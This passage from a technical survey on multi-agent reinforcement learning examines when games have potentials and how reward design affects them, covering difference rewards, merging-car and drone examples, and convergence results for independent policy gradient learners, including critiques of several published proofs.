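Suppose that in the loading-bay example both robots receive 1 if robot 1 is at the bay when robot 2's parcel arrives. The game then has a potential, because the robots share the same reward. Suppose instead that each robot receives a difference reward at each step. By round 2, robot 1 is already at the bay or elsewhere, so replacing its current action changes nothing and it always receives 0. Robot 2 receives the full 1 if it sends the parcel while robot 1 is at the bay. If p is the probability that robot 1 drives to the bay and q the probability that robot 2 sends the parcel, the returns are J_1 = 0 and J_2 = pq.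 Their mixed derivatives are 0 and 1, so the game fails the test. Robot 1 also no longer has any reason to drive to the bay, since its return is 0 either way.

Castellini and colleagues add up such differences over the rest of an episode, using the averaged default, and offer a proof that this leaves the expected gradient of the team's return unchanged. They treat the subtracted sum as if the agent's current action could not affect it, but the action can change the later states in that sum. In the loading-bay game, robot 1's true gradient is q, but their rule gives 0. They still report that their method can significantly outperform other multi-agent policy gradient methods, particularly with more agents. Lower noise may outweigh the bias when each agent has little effect on later states.

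We can repair difference rewards for Markov games in several ways:

- **Replace the whole policy.** Pay agent i the team's return minus the return the team would get if agent i followed a default policy from the start. The second return depends only on the other agents' policies, so the team's return is a potential for any transitions and any policy class. The designer has to simulate an extra run for each agent, in which the others may react differently.
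- **Replace the agent's state as well as its action.** This works if transitions are decoupled and each policy reads only the agent's own state. In the loading-bay game, we would compare the outcome with one in which robot 1 is away, so robot 1 would receive the 1 it helped to produce.
- **Use long-run values.** An algorithm called COMA, from 2018, subtracts an average from the team's expected future return rather than from its current reward. The agent's current action cannot change this average, which depends only on the current state and the others' current actions. But the expected return depends on everyone's actions and shifts as they learn, so it is hard to estimate. Castellini and colleagues designed their method to avoid that problem.

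*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the first approach to pairs of language models. A Thinker writes reasoning about a mathematics problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's reward is the pair's result minus the result the Solver gets when answering alone. The Thinker cannot affect that second result, so this reward gives it the same incentives as a common reward. But under a plain common reward, a correct answer reinforces the Thinker's text even if the Solver didn't need it.

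The Solver cannot have a matching reward, because the pair produces no answer without the Solver. Its reward instead mixes the pair's result with the result the Solver gets when working alone. If the mix is a fixed weighted average, the game has a weighted potential, but this potential also includes the Solver's accuracy when working alone.

Li and colleagues trained four models with one algorithm, and with their method accuracy was 1 to 2.2 percentage points higher than with a shared reward on 500 test problems similar to the training problems. With a second algorithm, accuracy rose by 1.4 points for one model and fell by 2.6 for another. Differences this small could be due to chance on 500 problems. Results on other tests were mixed. On one set of contest problems, accuracy rose from 42.5 to 52.5 per cent for one model and fell from 57.5 to 45 per cent for another. Their method also used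 extra evaluations, so the two methods did not use the same amount of computation.

### Own costs and symmetric pairs

Vehicles and other agents with separate owners usually have goals of their own. Suppose agent i's reward is

r_i = c_i(x_i, a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} h_ij(x_i, x_j),

where c_i depends only on its own state and action, and h_ij is its reward or penalty for its position relative to agent j. If both agents in every pair receive the same amount, so that h_ij(x_i, x_j) = h_ji(x_j, x_i), define

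φ = Σ_i c_i + Σ_{i<j} h_ij.

The second sum counts each pair once. The difference r_i − φ contains only the other agents' own terms and the pairs that do not include agent i. If transitions are decoupled and each agent's policy depends only on its own state, the discounted sum of φ is a potential, by the theorem on decoupled states.

Guo and Zhang write the pairwise terms as functions of the difference x_i − x_j. Their condition is h_ij(z) = h_ji(−z), because agent j's difference, x_j − x_i, is the negative of agent i's.

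The sum of all rewards counts each pairwise term twice, while the potential counts it once, so the potential gives conflicts half the weight they have in the group's total. To make separate learners climb the total, the designer can double every pairwise term in the rewards. Each agent's reward then equals the total minus what the total would be if that agent were absent, which is called a difference reward.

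Suppose two cars reach a merge at the same time. Car 1 loses 2 points if it yields, and car 2 loses 3 points if it yields. If neither yields, each loses 10.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Reward of car 1 | Reward of car 2 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes | goes | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| yields | goes | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| goes | yields | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| yields | yields | −2 | −3 | −5 |

If car 1 switches from going to yielding while car 2 goes, car 1's reward and the potential both rise by 8. In the other three comparisons, the switching car's reward and the potential also change by the same amount. The game has two equilibria, one where only car 1 yields and one where only car 2 yields. The potential is higher when car 1 yields, because car 1 has the smaller penalty for yielding.

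Suppose car 2 loses only 2 when neither car yields. Car 2 then always goes, so car 1 has to yield. If both cars start by going, and then car 1 yields, car 2 yields, car 1 goes and car 2 goes, the moving cars gain 8, −3, 2 and 1 in turn. These gains add up to 8, the difference between the two penalties. In a game with an exact potential they would add up to zero, because the cars end where they started. This game therefore has no exact potential, and any shared function must be wrong by at least 2 on some move.

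The two-car game can still have a weighted potential, because multiplying car 2's rewards by 5 makes the penalties equal. With three or more cars, different pairs may need conflicting weights.

A designer who wants car 1 to give way can instead use penalties that depend only on each car's own action. If car 2 loses 11 points for yielding and both cars still lose 10 when neither yields, car 2 always goes and the game has a potential.

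Symmetric penalties don't help if one car reacts to the other. Let car 1 yield with probability p, and let car 2 see car 1's choice. Car 2 goes if car 1 yields, and yields with probability v if car 1 goes. With the original penalties, J_1 − J_2 = −2p + 3(1 − p)v. Its mixed derivative in p and v is −3, so the game fails the test. Car 1 can now influence whether car 2 incurs the penalty for yielding, which appears only in car 2's reward.

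### The driving and coverage studies

This reaction also affects the highway study by Yan and Liu, in which one car merges from a ramp among eight others. Each car's reward penalises acceleration, deviations from a speed of 15 metres per second, short times to collision, and arriving at the merge point at nearly the same time as another car. The formulas for the penalties between pairs of cars are symmetric. Yan and Liu's theorem also allows each car to weight these penalties differently, but the example with penalties of 10 and 2 shows that the two cars in a pair must use equal weights.

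The proof assumes that changing one car's actions leaves the other cars' paths unaffected. But the network that drives the cars takes as input the distance and relative speed of the cars ahead and behind, so one car's actions can change the others' paths. The total of φ is still a sensible training objective, but the theorem does not show that it is a potential for these policies.

Yan and Liu compared the trained network with single-agent learning, in which only the merging car learned and the others followed a standard rule-based driver model. They then tested both on 100 merges from recorded traffic on a California highway and compared them with the human drivers.

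| Who drives the merging car | Collisions per 100 merges | Average smallest gap (m) | Average speed (m/s) | Average jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 0 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Single-agent learning | 3.6 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| Training on the total of φ | 0 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 0.7 |

The jointly trained policy was the smoothest and kept the largest gaps, though human drivers were faster. In simulation, both learned policies collided in about 3 per cent of merges when the other cars drove at constant speed. The experiment compares joint training with training a single car, so to find out whether the potential itself helps, we would also have to train the same cars with asymmetric penalties.

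In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) look for initial policies that a few training steps can adapt to a new merging game. They prove that choosing these initial policies is a potential game if every new merging game is one and no agent's adaptation depends on the others' policies. But their algorithm adapts by gradient steps, which do depend on the others' policies, so the result doesn't cover it. With gradient steps, an agent's initial policy affects how the others adapt, which in turn affects that agent's own residual term. In their driving tests, the algorithm adapted faster than ordinary pretraining.

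Chen and Paternain reward each drone with the area it sees minus its overlaps with other drones, and these pairwise terms are also symmetric. With two drones, this reward equals the area that only that drone sees, which is exactly its difference reward for the total area covered.

With three or more drones, the pairwise terms no longer add up to the area covered. If three drones all see the same 10 square metres, the potential is 30 − 30 = 0, although they cover 10. Each drone's reward is 10 − 20 = −10, so each gains 10 by looking elsewhere, even at an empty area. A true difference reward would be 0 here. The leftover term that Chen and Paternain print omits overlaps between the other drones, so it is complete only for two drones, but the omission does not change the potential.

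### Replacing the payoff table

Instead of designing rewards from scratch, Lakheshar and Rezagholi (2026), in *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning*, start from any one-shot game and compute a nearby game with an ordinal potential, which rises exactly when the deviating agent's payoff does. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a point for every joint action, and an arrow for every switch by one player that does not lower its payoff. Label the arrow with the player's gain.
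2. Merge all points that can reach one another along the arrows. Play could go round such a group without any player losing, so the potential must be constant within it.
3. Give groups without incoming arrows the value 0. Then go through the other groups in the order of the arrows. For each incoming arrow, add its gain to the value of the group it comes from, and use the largest result.
4. Pay every player this value instead of its original payoff.

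In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 if only one player defects and 3 if both do, the same potential as before. Learning therefore still ends at mutual defection, even though both players now receive the same reward. In matching pennies, the four outcomes form one group, so every payoff becomes 0 and any behaviour is an equilibrium.

The algorithm never makes a player prefer a switch that would lower its original payoff. The older method of Candogan and colleagues, which finds the closest exact potential game, stays nearer to the original payoffs but can reverse a player's preference. Lakheshar and Rezagholi also prove that an outcome remains an equilibrium if any player switching alone would have lowered its own payoff in the original game, and that no pure equilibrium of the new game uses an action that was always worse than another in the original.

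They tested the algorithm on 1,000 random games between two players with ten actions each, and on 1,000 between three players with four actions each. The players learned by the replicator equation, an idealised form of the standard reinforcement learning algorithm Q-learning.

| Games | Converged with original payoffs | Converged with new payoffs | Average original payoff, original game | Average original payoff, new game |
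|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 10 actions | 8.6% | 96.6% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 3 players, 4 actions | 11.8% | 90.6% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Players thus gave up about 4 and 1 per cent of their average payoff for stability. The convergence rates overstate the benefit somewhat, because the simulation of each original game stopped as soon as the new version had converged, and some of the original games might have converged later.

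Losses can be larger in some games. In a variant of matching pennies, the winner receives 1 and the loser 0, except that one winning outcome pays h. The algorithm again sets every payoff to 0, and the players' total can fall by (h − 1)/(2 + 2h). This loss is always below one half, although Lakheshar and Rezagholi write that it can be arbitrarily large. The change in the payoffs has no upper limit, since the algorithm replaces h with 0.

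The algorithm also needs the whole payoff table, which covers 10 billion joint actions for ten players with ten actions each. Lakheshar and Rezagholi leave Markov games for future work.

### Whose game do the new rewards solve?

The main objection to all these methods is that learners may solve a different game from the one the designer cares about. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives the sum of both payoffs. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of the new game, but an agent whose owner still cares about the original payoffs would do better by defecting. The monograph concludes that a designer should report this as a change to the problem, not as a faster way to solve it.

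If a change to the rewards leaves every agent's gains from deviating the same, it can't give a potential to a game that lacks one, because the total gain around every loop also stays the same. One such change is *potential-based shaping*, which adds γΨ_i(s′) − Ψ_i(s) to agent i's reward whenever the state changes from s to s′. Ψ_i is a function the designer chooses and is unrelated to the game's potential Φ. Over an endless run, the added terms cancel except for −Ψ_i at the starting state, which no policy can affect. Shaping can speed up learning without changing the equilibria, but it can't make a failing game pass. Apart from changing the units of reward, any change that does must alter someone's incentives.

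That matters little if one organisation owns all the agents. The owner of a fleet of drones cares about the area the fleet covers, and each drone's reward is only a training signal. The danger is that the designer chooses a potential that isn't the owner's goal, as in the beach example.

If the agents have different owners, the designer can implement the new rewards by charging each agent for the losses it causes the others, compared with taking its default action. Agent i's payoff after the charge is the sum of everyone's payoffs minus a term that does not depend on its action, so the sum is a potential. In the prisoner's dilemma, let cooperation be the default. An agent that defects against a cooperator pays 3, because the other's payoff falls from 3 to 0. This leaves it with 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. An agent that defects against a defector pays 4 and ends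 up with −3 instead of 0. Both agents therefore cooperate, and neither is charged.

Road tolls work similarly. In an example from the same monograph, drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Without a toll, everyone takes the second road and the trip takes an hour. A toll worth x hours of a driver's time splits the traffic evenly, which lowers the average travel time to 45 minutes. But the toll and the travel time on the second road still add up to an hour, so drivers are better off only if they get the money back.

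Difference rewards paid in cash can also add up to more than the team earns. In another of the monograph's examples, three workers produce 14 together, but their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15. The *Shapley value*, which averages each worker's contribution over all the orders in which they could join, divides the 14 exactly. But the computation grows quickly with the number of workers, because it requires the value of every possible subgroup.

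If payments are impossible, we can still keep the new rewards close to the old ones. If each agent's new reward differs from its old one by at most δ at every step, the bound for near-team games also applies, so at an equilibrium of the new game no agent can gain more than 2δ/(1 − γ) under its original reward by changing only its own policy.

For example, we could replace the two cars' penalties of 10 and 2 with 6 for both. The game then has a potential, but also a new equilibrium in which car 2 yields, even though its owner would gain 1 under the original reward if the car went instead. We can measure such gains by retraining one agent at a time on its original reward, as Kalanther and colleagues did. Neither Yan and Liu nor Lakheshar and Rezagholi report this measurement. The average payoffs in the table above are not a substitute for it, because a group can do well on average while one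 member could still gain a lot by deviating.

Lakheshar and Rezagholi also suggest using the new rewards only at the start of training and then returning to the original ones. They have not tested this, but it could help agents settle the parts of the game where their interests agree. If the first phase ends at an outcome where any player who deviated alone would get a lower original payoff, gradient learners will stay there after the switch. Matching pennies has no such outcome, so the players will start to cycle again.

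## What independent learning achieves once a game passes

When a game has a potential, agents that each follow the gradient of their own return get close to a Nash equilibrium without exchanging any information. Leonardos and colleagues prove this for games with finitely many states and actions, and later work speeds up learning and reduces the information agents need. However, the equilibrium may be a poor one. The results also assume that each agent treats the others as fixed, and most assume that agents see the whole state.

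### Why separate steps reach an equilibrium

Each agent keeps a table of action probabilities with one row per state. After a gradient step, a row may no longer be a valid set of probabilities, so the agent replaces it with the closest valid row (a *projection*). The proof has three steps.

The agents' separate steps together equal one projected gradient step on Φ. By the gradient identity, agent i's gradient is its part of the gradient of Φ. The projection treats each row on its own, so projecting each agent's rows separately gives the same result as projecting the whole table at once.

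**Φ rises.** Leonardos and colleagues show that Φ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β = 2nγA/(1 − γ)³ per unit of change in the policies, for n agents with at most A actions each. With the step size η = 1/β, no update overshoots, and each one raises Φ by at least η/2 times the squared length of the projected gradient. The projected gradient is the actual change in the policies divided by η. Since Φ has a maximum, it cannot keep rising by large amounts, so the projected gradient must become small at some point. (The printed proof leaves out the division by η, but the final count of updates is correct once we restore it.)

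**Where no agent's gradient helps, the policies are an equilibrium.** If the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Switching from π_i to π_i′ changes its return by

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d′(s) Σ_a π_i′(a | s) A_i(s, a).

The *advantage* A_i(s, a) is what agent i gains by taking action a once in state s and then returning to its current policy, and d′(s) is the share of discounted time that play spends in s under the new policy. The slope of the return in the direction of π_i′ is the same expression, with the current share d(s) in place of d′(s). If a new policy would do better, some action has a positive advantage in some state. Shifting a little probability to that action raises the return if play currently reaches the state, which it does when play can start in every state.

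A small slope therefore implies a small possible gain, but how small depends on how rarely play visits the states that matter. Leonardos and colleagues measure this with D, the largest ratio of the share of time any policy spends in a state to the probability of starting there.

Putting the steps together, one of the first

T = 16nγD²SAΦ_max / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

policies is an equilibrium to within ε, where S is the number of states and Φ_max the most that Φ can rise.

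### What the bound predicts

For two agents with two actions each and γ = 0.9, the step size is 0.001/7.2, or about 0.00014. Suppose these agents play the left-right game at every step, and earn 1 for going left together, 0.5 for going right together and 0 otherwise. Returns then lie between 0 and 10. To guarantee that no agent can gain more than 0.1, the bound requires 5.8 billion updates.

If both agents go left with probability q, each update adds about 0.00104(q − 1/3) to q. Starting from q = 0.5, both agents reach q = 1, an exact equilibrium, after about 1,300 updates.

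The bound covers the worst game of a given size, so it does not estimate the learning time in any particular game. It is more useful for showing how the number of updates can grow. In the bound, this number rises in proportion to the number of agents, although the number of joint actions rises exponentially. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number of updates by 100, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ by 100,000. The theorem also guarantees only that some policy reached during learning is close to an equilibrium, without identifying which one.

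Real agents have to estimate their gradients from play. In Leonardos and colleagues' method, each agent estimates its gradient from its total reward in one episode of random length, and chooses a random action with probability ε² to keep the estimates from becoming too noisy. The number of updates then grows like 1/ε⁶, so making ε ten times smaller can require a million times as many updates.

### Faster rules and weaker information

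The plain gradient is small wherever play rarely goes. *Natural policy gradient* removes this effect by rescaling the gradient, which gives the rule

π_i(a | s) ← π_i(a | s) · exp(ηA_i(s, a)/(1 − γ)) / normaliser.

Under natural policy gradient, the policy at each state changes at a speed that depends on the advantages there, not on how often the agents visit it. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the policies themselves converge to an equilibrium when the step size is small and constant. Despite the "Always" in the title, the proof assumes that the rule's fixed points are isolated. A game in which an agent is indifferent between two actions at equilibrium can violate this assumption, because every mixture of the two may then be a fixed point. The small step size also matters because the same rule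 can behave chaotically with large steps, even in one-shot congestion games.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, obtain a faster rate by using the *suboptimality gap* δ, the smallest difference in value between an agent's best and second-best actions. Earlier proofs show that each update raises Φ by an amount related to the square of the largest gain still available to any agent. With a gap, the rise is related to the gain itself. In a one-shot game, the average gain available over K updates is at most

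(2φ_max/K)(1 + 2√n/(cδ)),

where φ_max bounds the potential and c is the lowest probability that any agent gives to its best actions during learning. For one round of the left-right game with rewards 1 and 0.5, this is about 47/K if both agents start at even odds. If both start by going left with probability 0.334, they are almost indifferent, δ is 0.001, and the bound rises to about 17,000/K. To avoid such starts, Sun and colleagues assume only that the gap is positive in the limit, but the faster rate then begins after a delay of unknown length.

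Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, remove the visit frequencies in another way. Each agent adds its estimated action values directly to its probabilities, then projects the result back to a valid probability distribution. The resulting bound does not contain the number of states, so it can apply to games with infinitely many states. When the agents learn from samples, Ding and colleagues assume that each agent's action values are a linear function of known features, whatever policies the agents use. This is a strong assumption, because the same features have to describe the consequences of every joint policy.

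The same paper also shows that two agents can approach equilibrium without knowing whether they are partners or opponents, if each looks one gradient step ahead and smooths its value estimates. This holds both when their rewards are identical and when one's gain is the other's loss. For example, the method approaches equilibrium in matching pennies, where plain gradient learning does not.

These methods need either exact values or episodes during which all policies stay fixed. *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues, 2022) drops both requirements. Each agent sees only the state and its own rewards, and need not know that other agents exist. As in the same group's work on near-potential games, each agent updates its value estimates quickly and its policy slowly, so the other agents' policies change little while it estimates. The policies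 approach the set of equilibria with probability 1, provided that some joint action, if repeated, would keep play moving among all the states.

Etesami adds a rate for agents that learn from one reward at a time in a single unbroken run of play. The bound on the average gain available has a part that shrinks like T^(−2/15) over T steps, so making that part ten times smaller takes about 32 million times as many steps. The bound does not shrink to zero, because it also contains a fixed term for how strongly one agent's action can change the transitions. This term remains even in an exact potential game.

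Convex Markov games allow objectives other than a sum of rewards, such as visiting all states equally often. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* proves that stationary points are still equilibria if each objective is concave in how often agents visit states and take actions. The paper also lowers the number of samples needed from order 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁴ when the game has a potential and a simulator can start from any state.

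| Work | What the agents learn from | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | exact gradients / episodes | 1/ε² updates / 1/ε⁶ updates |
| Fox and colleagues | exact advantages | policies converge, no rate |
| Sun and colleagues | exact advantages | 1/ε updates, after a delay |
| Ding and colleagues | exact values / episodes | 1/ε² updates / 1/ε⁵ samples |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | own rewards, one at a time | approach the set of equilibria, no rate |
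| *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* | simulator / episodes | 1/ε⁴ samples / 1/ε⁵ samples |
| Etesami | own rewards, one at a time | T^(−2/15) plus fixed terms |

### Limits that all agents share

Agents sometimes have to respect a joint limit, for example on total pollution. *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) changes each agent's reward from r_i to r_i − λc, where c is the quantity being limited and λ is an adjustable weight. Because the same amount is subtracted from every agent's reward, the new game still has a potential, Φ minus λ times the expected total of c. The algorithm lets the agents learn an equilibrium of this game, raises λ if they exceed the limit or lowers it if they stay below, and repeats. At the end it draws one of the resulting policies at random.

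Feng and colleagues assume that each agent can always bring the cost below the limit alone, whatever the others do. This fails for a pollution limit if the other agents can exceed it by themselves. Given this assumption, they state that the best penalty weight recovers the best value of Φ that the limit permits, and that violations of the limit shrink towards zero as the algorithm runs.

A small example contradicts both statements. Two agents each choose whether to act. They earn 2 each if both act, 1 each if neither does and 0 otherwise. They share a cost of 1 if both act and 0 otherwise, and the average cost must not exceed one half. Either agent can bring the cost to zero by not acting. Independent agents do best within the limit by each acting with probability 0.71, which earns them about 1.09 each. The pricing calculation instead gives 1.5, the value of both acting half the time and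 neither acting the other half, which the agents cannot do without a shared signal. The algorithm can end up alternating between both acting and neither acting. The final policy drawn then breaks the limit half the time, so the agents meet the limit only on average over many draws.

### The experiments

Most experiments use a game that Leonardos and colleagues designed, which closely resembles the eight-player congestion game described earlier. Eight agents again choose among four facilities, with D the most rewarding. The main difference is that if more than four agents choose the same facility, the game moves to a "distancing" state, where every facility gives much lower rewards. The game returns to the safe state only when no facility has more than two agents.

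The agents learned from batches of 20 episodes of 20 steps, with γ = 0.99. In all ten runs, four agents settled on C and four on D in the safe state, and two settled on each facility in the distancing state. The step size was 0.0001, about 6,000 times larger than the theorem allows, so the theorem's limit was far stricter than this game required. With a step size of 0.001, learning did not converge reliably.

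These runs do not test the theorem, because the game has no exact potential. The loop argument from the earlier congestion game also applies here. One agent can move the game into a permanent distancing state. A second agent's choice in that state matters only if the game reaches it, but that choice need not affect the first agent.

Fox and colleagues compared plain and natural gradients on the same game and on a routing game, where four agents travel through a small network and earn less on crowded roads. In the routing game, plain gradient learning took about 2,000 updates, with a long stretch of almost no progress, while natural gradient learning took about 50. With five or more agents, plain gradient learning did not finish within 3,000 updates, while natural gradient learning needed fewer than 100 even with eight agents.

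The routing game has up to 6⁴ = 1,296 joint positions. Play rarely visits most of them, and the plain gradient is weak there. But the comparison probably overstates the natural gradient's advantage, because both methods used a step size of 0.0001, which changes policies much more under the natural rule. Fox and colleagues also describe the routing game as a Markov potential game, but policies depend on everyone's positions, so one agent's choice of road can change whether two others later share a road. In a version with three agents, where each agent receives a reward of 1 divided by the number of agents on its road, the gains around one loop of single-agent policy changes add up to 1, whereas an exact potential requires them to add up to 0.

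On the distancing game, Sun and colleagues searched for the best step sizes for natural gradient and one version of plain gradient, and reused the step size from earlier papers for the other methods. Natural gradient was again the fastest. They also tested a game in which three agents, with three, four and five actions, receive the same randomly drawn reward, so the game certainly has a potential. Natural gradient reached an equilibrium. Versions with an added term that keeps policies away from zero probabilities started well but did not reach an equilibrium. The suboptimality gap settled at a positive value, as their faster rate requires.

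The experiments suggest that separate learning often works well, including in some games without an exact potential, but they give little evidence about how much the potential contributes.

### Which equilibrium learning finds

A point may not be the maximum of Φ even if no agent can raise Φ with a small change of its own. In the left-right game with payoffs of 10 and 5, both agents are indifferent between left and right when each goes left with probability 1/3. This is an equilibrium and a saddle point of Φ, which rises if both probabilities move in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions. Learners that start there stay there. With small, equal steps, other learners end up going left if their two probabilities add up to more than 2/3 and right if they add up to less. If we draw the starting probabilities at random, 22 per cent of starts lead to both agents going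 right, which pays 5 instead of 10.

Leonardos and colleagues left open whether learning in Markov potential games avoids saddle points from almost every starting point, as some learning rules do in one-shot games.

Researchers compare outcomes by the *price of anarchy*, the best possible total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. It is 3 in the left-right game, because the agents average 3.3 each instead of 10 at the equilibrium where both go left with probability 1/3. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) also discusses an average version, introduced by Sakos and colleagues, for learners that start at random. In the left-right game, such learners average 0.78 × 10 + 0.22 × 5 = 8.9 each, which makes the average version about 1.13.

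An equilibrium of a potential game can be far worse than the best outcome. *Cities at Play* (2026) gives an example in which residents choose between neighbourhoods and the payoff in each depends on how many people live there. Such a game has a potential. In equilibrium, everyone lives in the same neighbourhood and the total payoff is 2δ, while the best arrangement gives 1 + δ. With δ = 0.01, the equilibrium total is about 2 per cent of the best total.

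### A high potential can be bad for the group

Even a learner that always found the maximum of Φ would not necessarily help the group. In the prisoner's dilemma and the fish war, discussed earlier, the better outcome is not an equilibrium. In other games, the potential can be higher at the worse of two equilibria.

Suppose two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. A hare is worth 3 to the hunter who catches it. Hunting the stag together is worth 4 to each, and hunting it alone is worth nothing. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. If we set the potential Φ to 0 when both hunt hares, it drops to −3 when one switches to the stag, because that hunter loses 3, and rises to −2 when the other joins, because the other gains 1. The potential is highest when both hunt hares, although the hunters then get 6 in total instead of 8. Gradient learners end up hunting the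 stag together only if their starting probabilities of choosing it add up to more than 1.5, which is true of one in eight random starts.

The mismatch can grow with the number of agents. *Airdrop Games* (2025) studies a project that gives its users equal shares of new digital tokens, which become more valuable if enough users make an effort. Suppose there are ten users, and each gains 3 if at least five make an effort that reduces their own reward by 1. When five contribute, the group's total reward rises by 30 − 5 = 25, but the potential changes by 3 − 5 = −2. The potential includes the effort of all five contributors but only the gain of the fifth, who brings the group to the threshold, so it is highest when nobody contributes.

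Some learning rules find the maximum of Φ regardless of where they start. In *log-linear learning*, agents revise their actions one at a time, usually picking the best one but sometimes making a mistake. As mistakes become rarer, the agents spend almost all their time where Φ is highest. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to Markov potential games. This rule would lead both agents left in the left-right game, but in the stag hunt it would lead them to the hares, where the group earns less. A designer who controls the rewards can avoid this problem by making Φ equal to the group's total reward.

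### Learners that anticipate each other

The gradient of agent i's return describes how that return changes if only agent i's policy changes. All the proofs above use this gradient, so they assume that each agent treats the others' policies as fixed when it calculates its step. An agent that expects the others to learn would calculate a different step, as in learning with opponent-learning awareness, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017.

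Suppose agent 1 expects agent 2 to take a gradient step of size b, and maximises J_1(θ_1, θ_2 + b∇_{θ_2}J_2). Agent 2's step depends on θ_1, so agent 1 can influence θ_2 and, through it, the residual term U_1(θ_2). That term drops out of agent 1's ordinary gradient, which treats θ_2 as fixed.

In the stag hunt, let p and q be the probabilities that hunters 1 and 2 go for the stag. Then J_1 = 3 − 3p + 4pq, and the ordinary gradient is 4q − 3. Hunter 2's expected step is b(4p − 3), so an anticipating hunter 1 follows

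4q − 3 + b(32p − 12).

If both hunters start at 0.6, the ordinary gradient is −0.6 and both end up hunting hares. With b = 0.1, the anticipating gradient is +0.12 and both end up hunting the stag, because each takes into account that its own willingness to hunt the stag makes the other more willing. Φ first falls from −2.16 to −2.25, then rises to −2, which is still below its maximum of 0.

Anticipation helps here, but learners that use it no longer climb Φ, so the convergence theorems do not apply to them. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, however, it makes agents defect slightly faster, because each agent's cooperation makes the other more inclined to defect.

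### When agents see only part of the state

The last step of the convergence proof requires that each agent can set its action probabilities separately in every state. An agent that cannot tell two states apart has to act the same way in both, so a policy where its gradient is zero may not be its best response to the other agents.

Suppose an agent moves twice and cannot tell the first move from the second. It earns 10 for going left both times, 5 for going right both times and 0 otherwise. If it goes left with probability p, its expected reward is 10p² + 5(1 − p)², and the slope is 30p − 10. A learner that follows this slope from below p = 1/3 ends at p = 0 and earns 5. The agent is in effect playing the left-right game with itself, so p = 0 is a stationary point but not an equilibrium, because the agent could earn 10 by changing its own policy.

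Because each agent's policy depends only on its own state, this affects many of the games that pass the test. The other agents' states usually follow a different distribution at each step, so agent i's average reward for the same state and action changes over time. If its policy does not depend on the step, it must behave the same way in a given state at every step, as in the example. Letting each policy also depend on the step solves this if the agents' states start and move independently. If their starting states are correlated, an agent's own past can also provide information about where the others are.

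With noisy observations, the best policy may depend on an agent's entire history of observations and actions. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* uses a limited-memory approximation that restores the missing step by giving each recent window of history its own action probabilities. The guarantee requires filter stability and play that visits enough of the possible windows.
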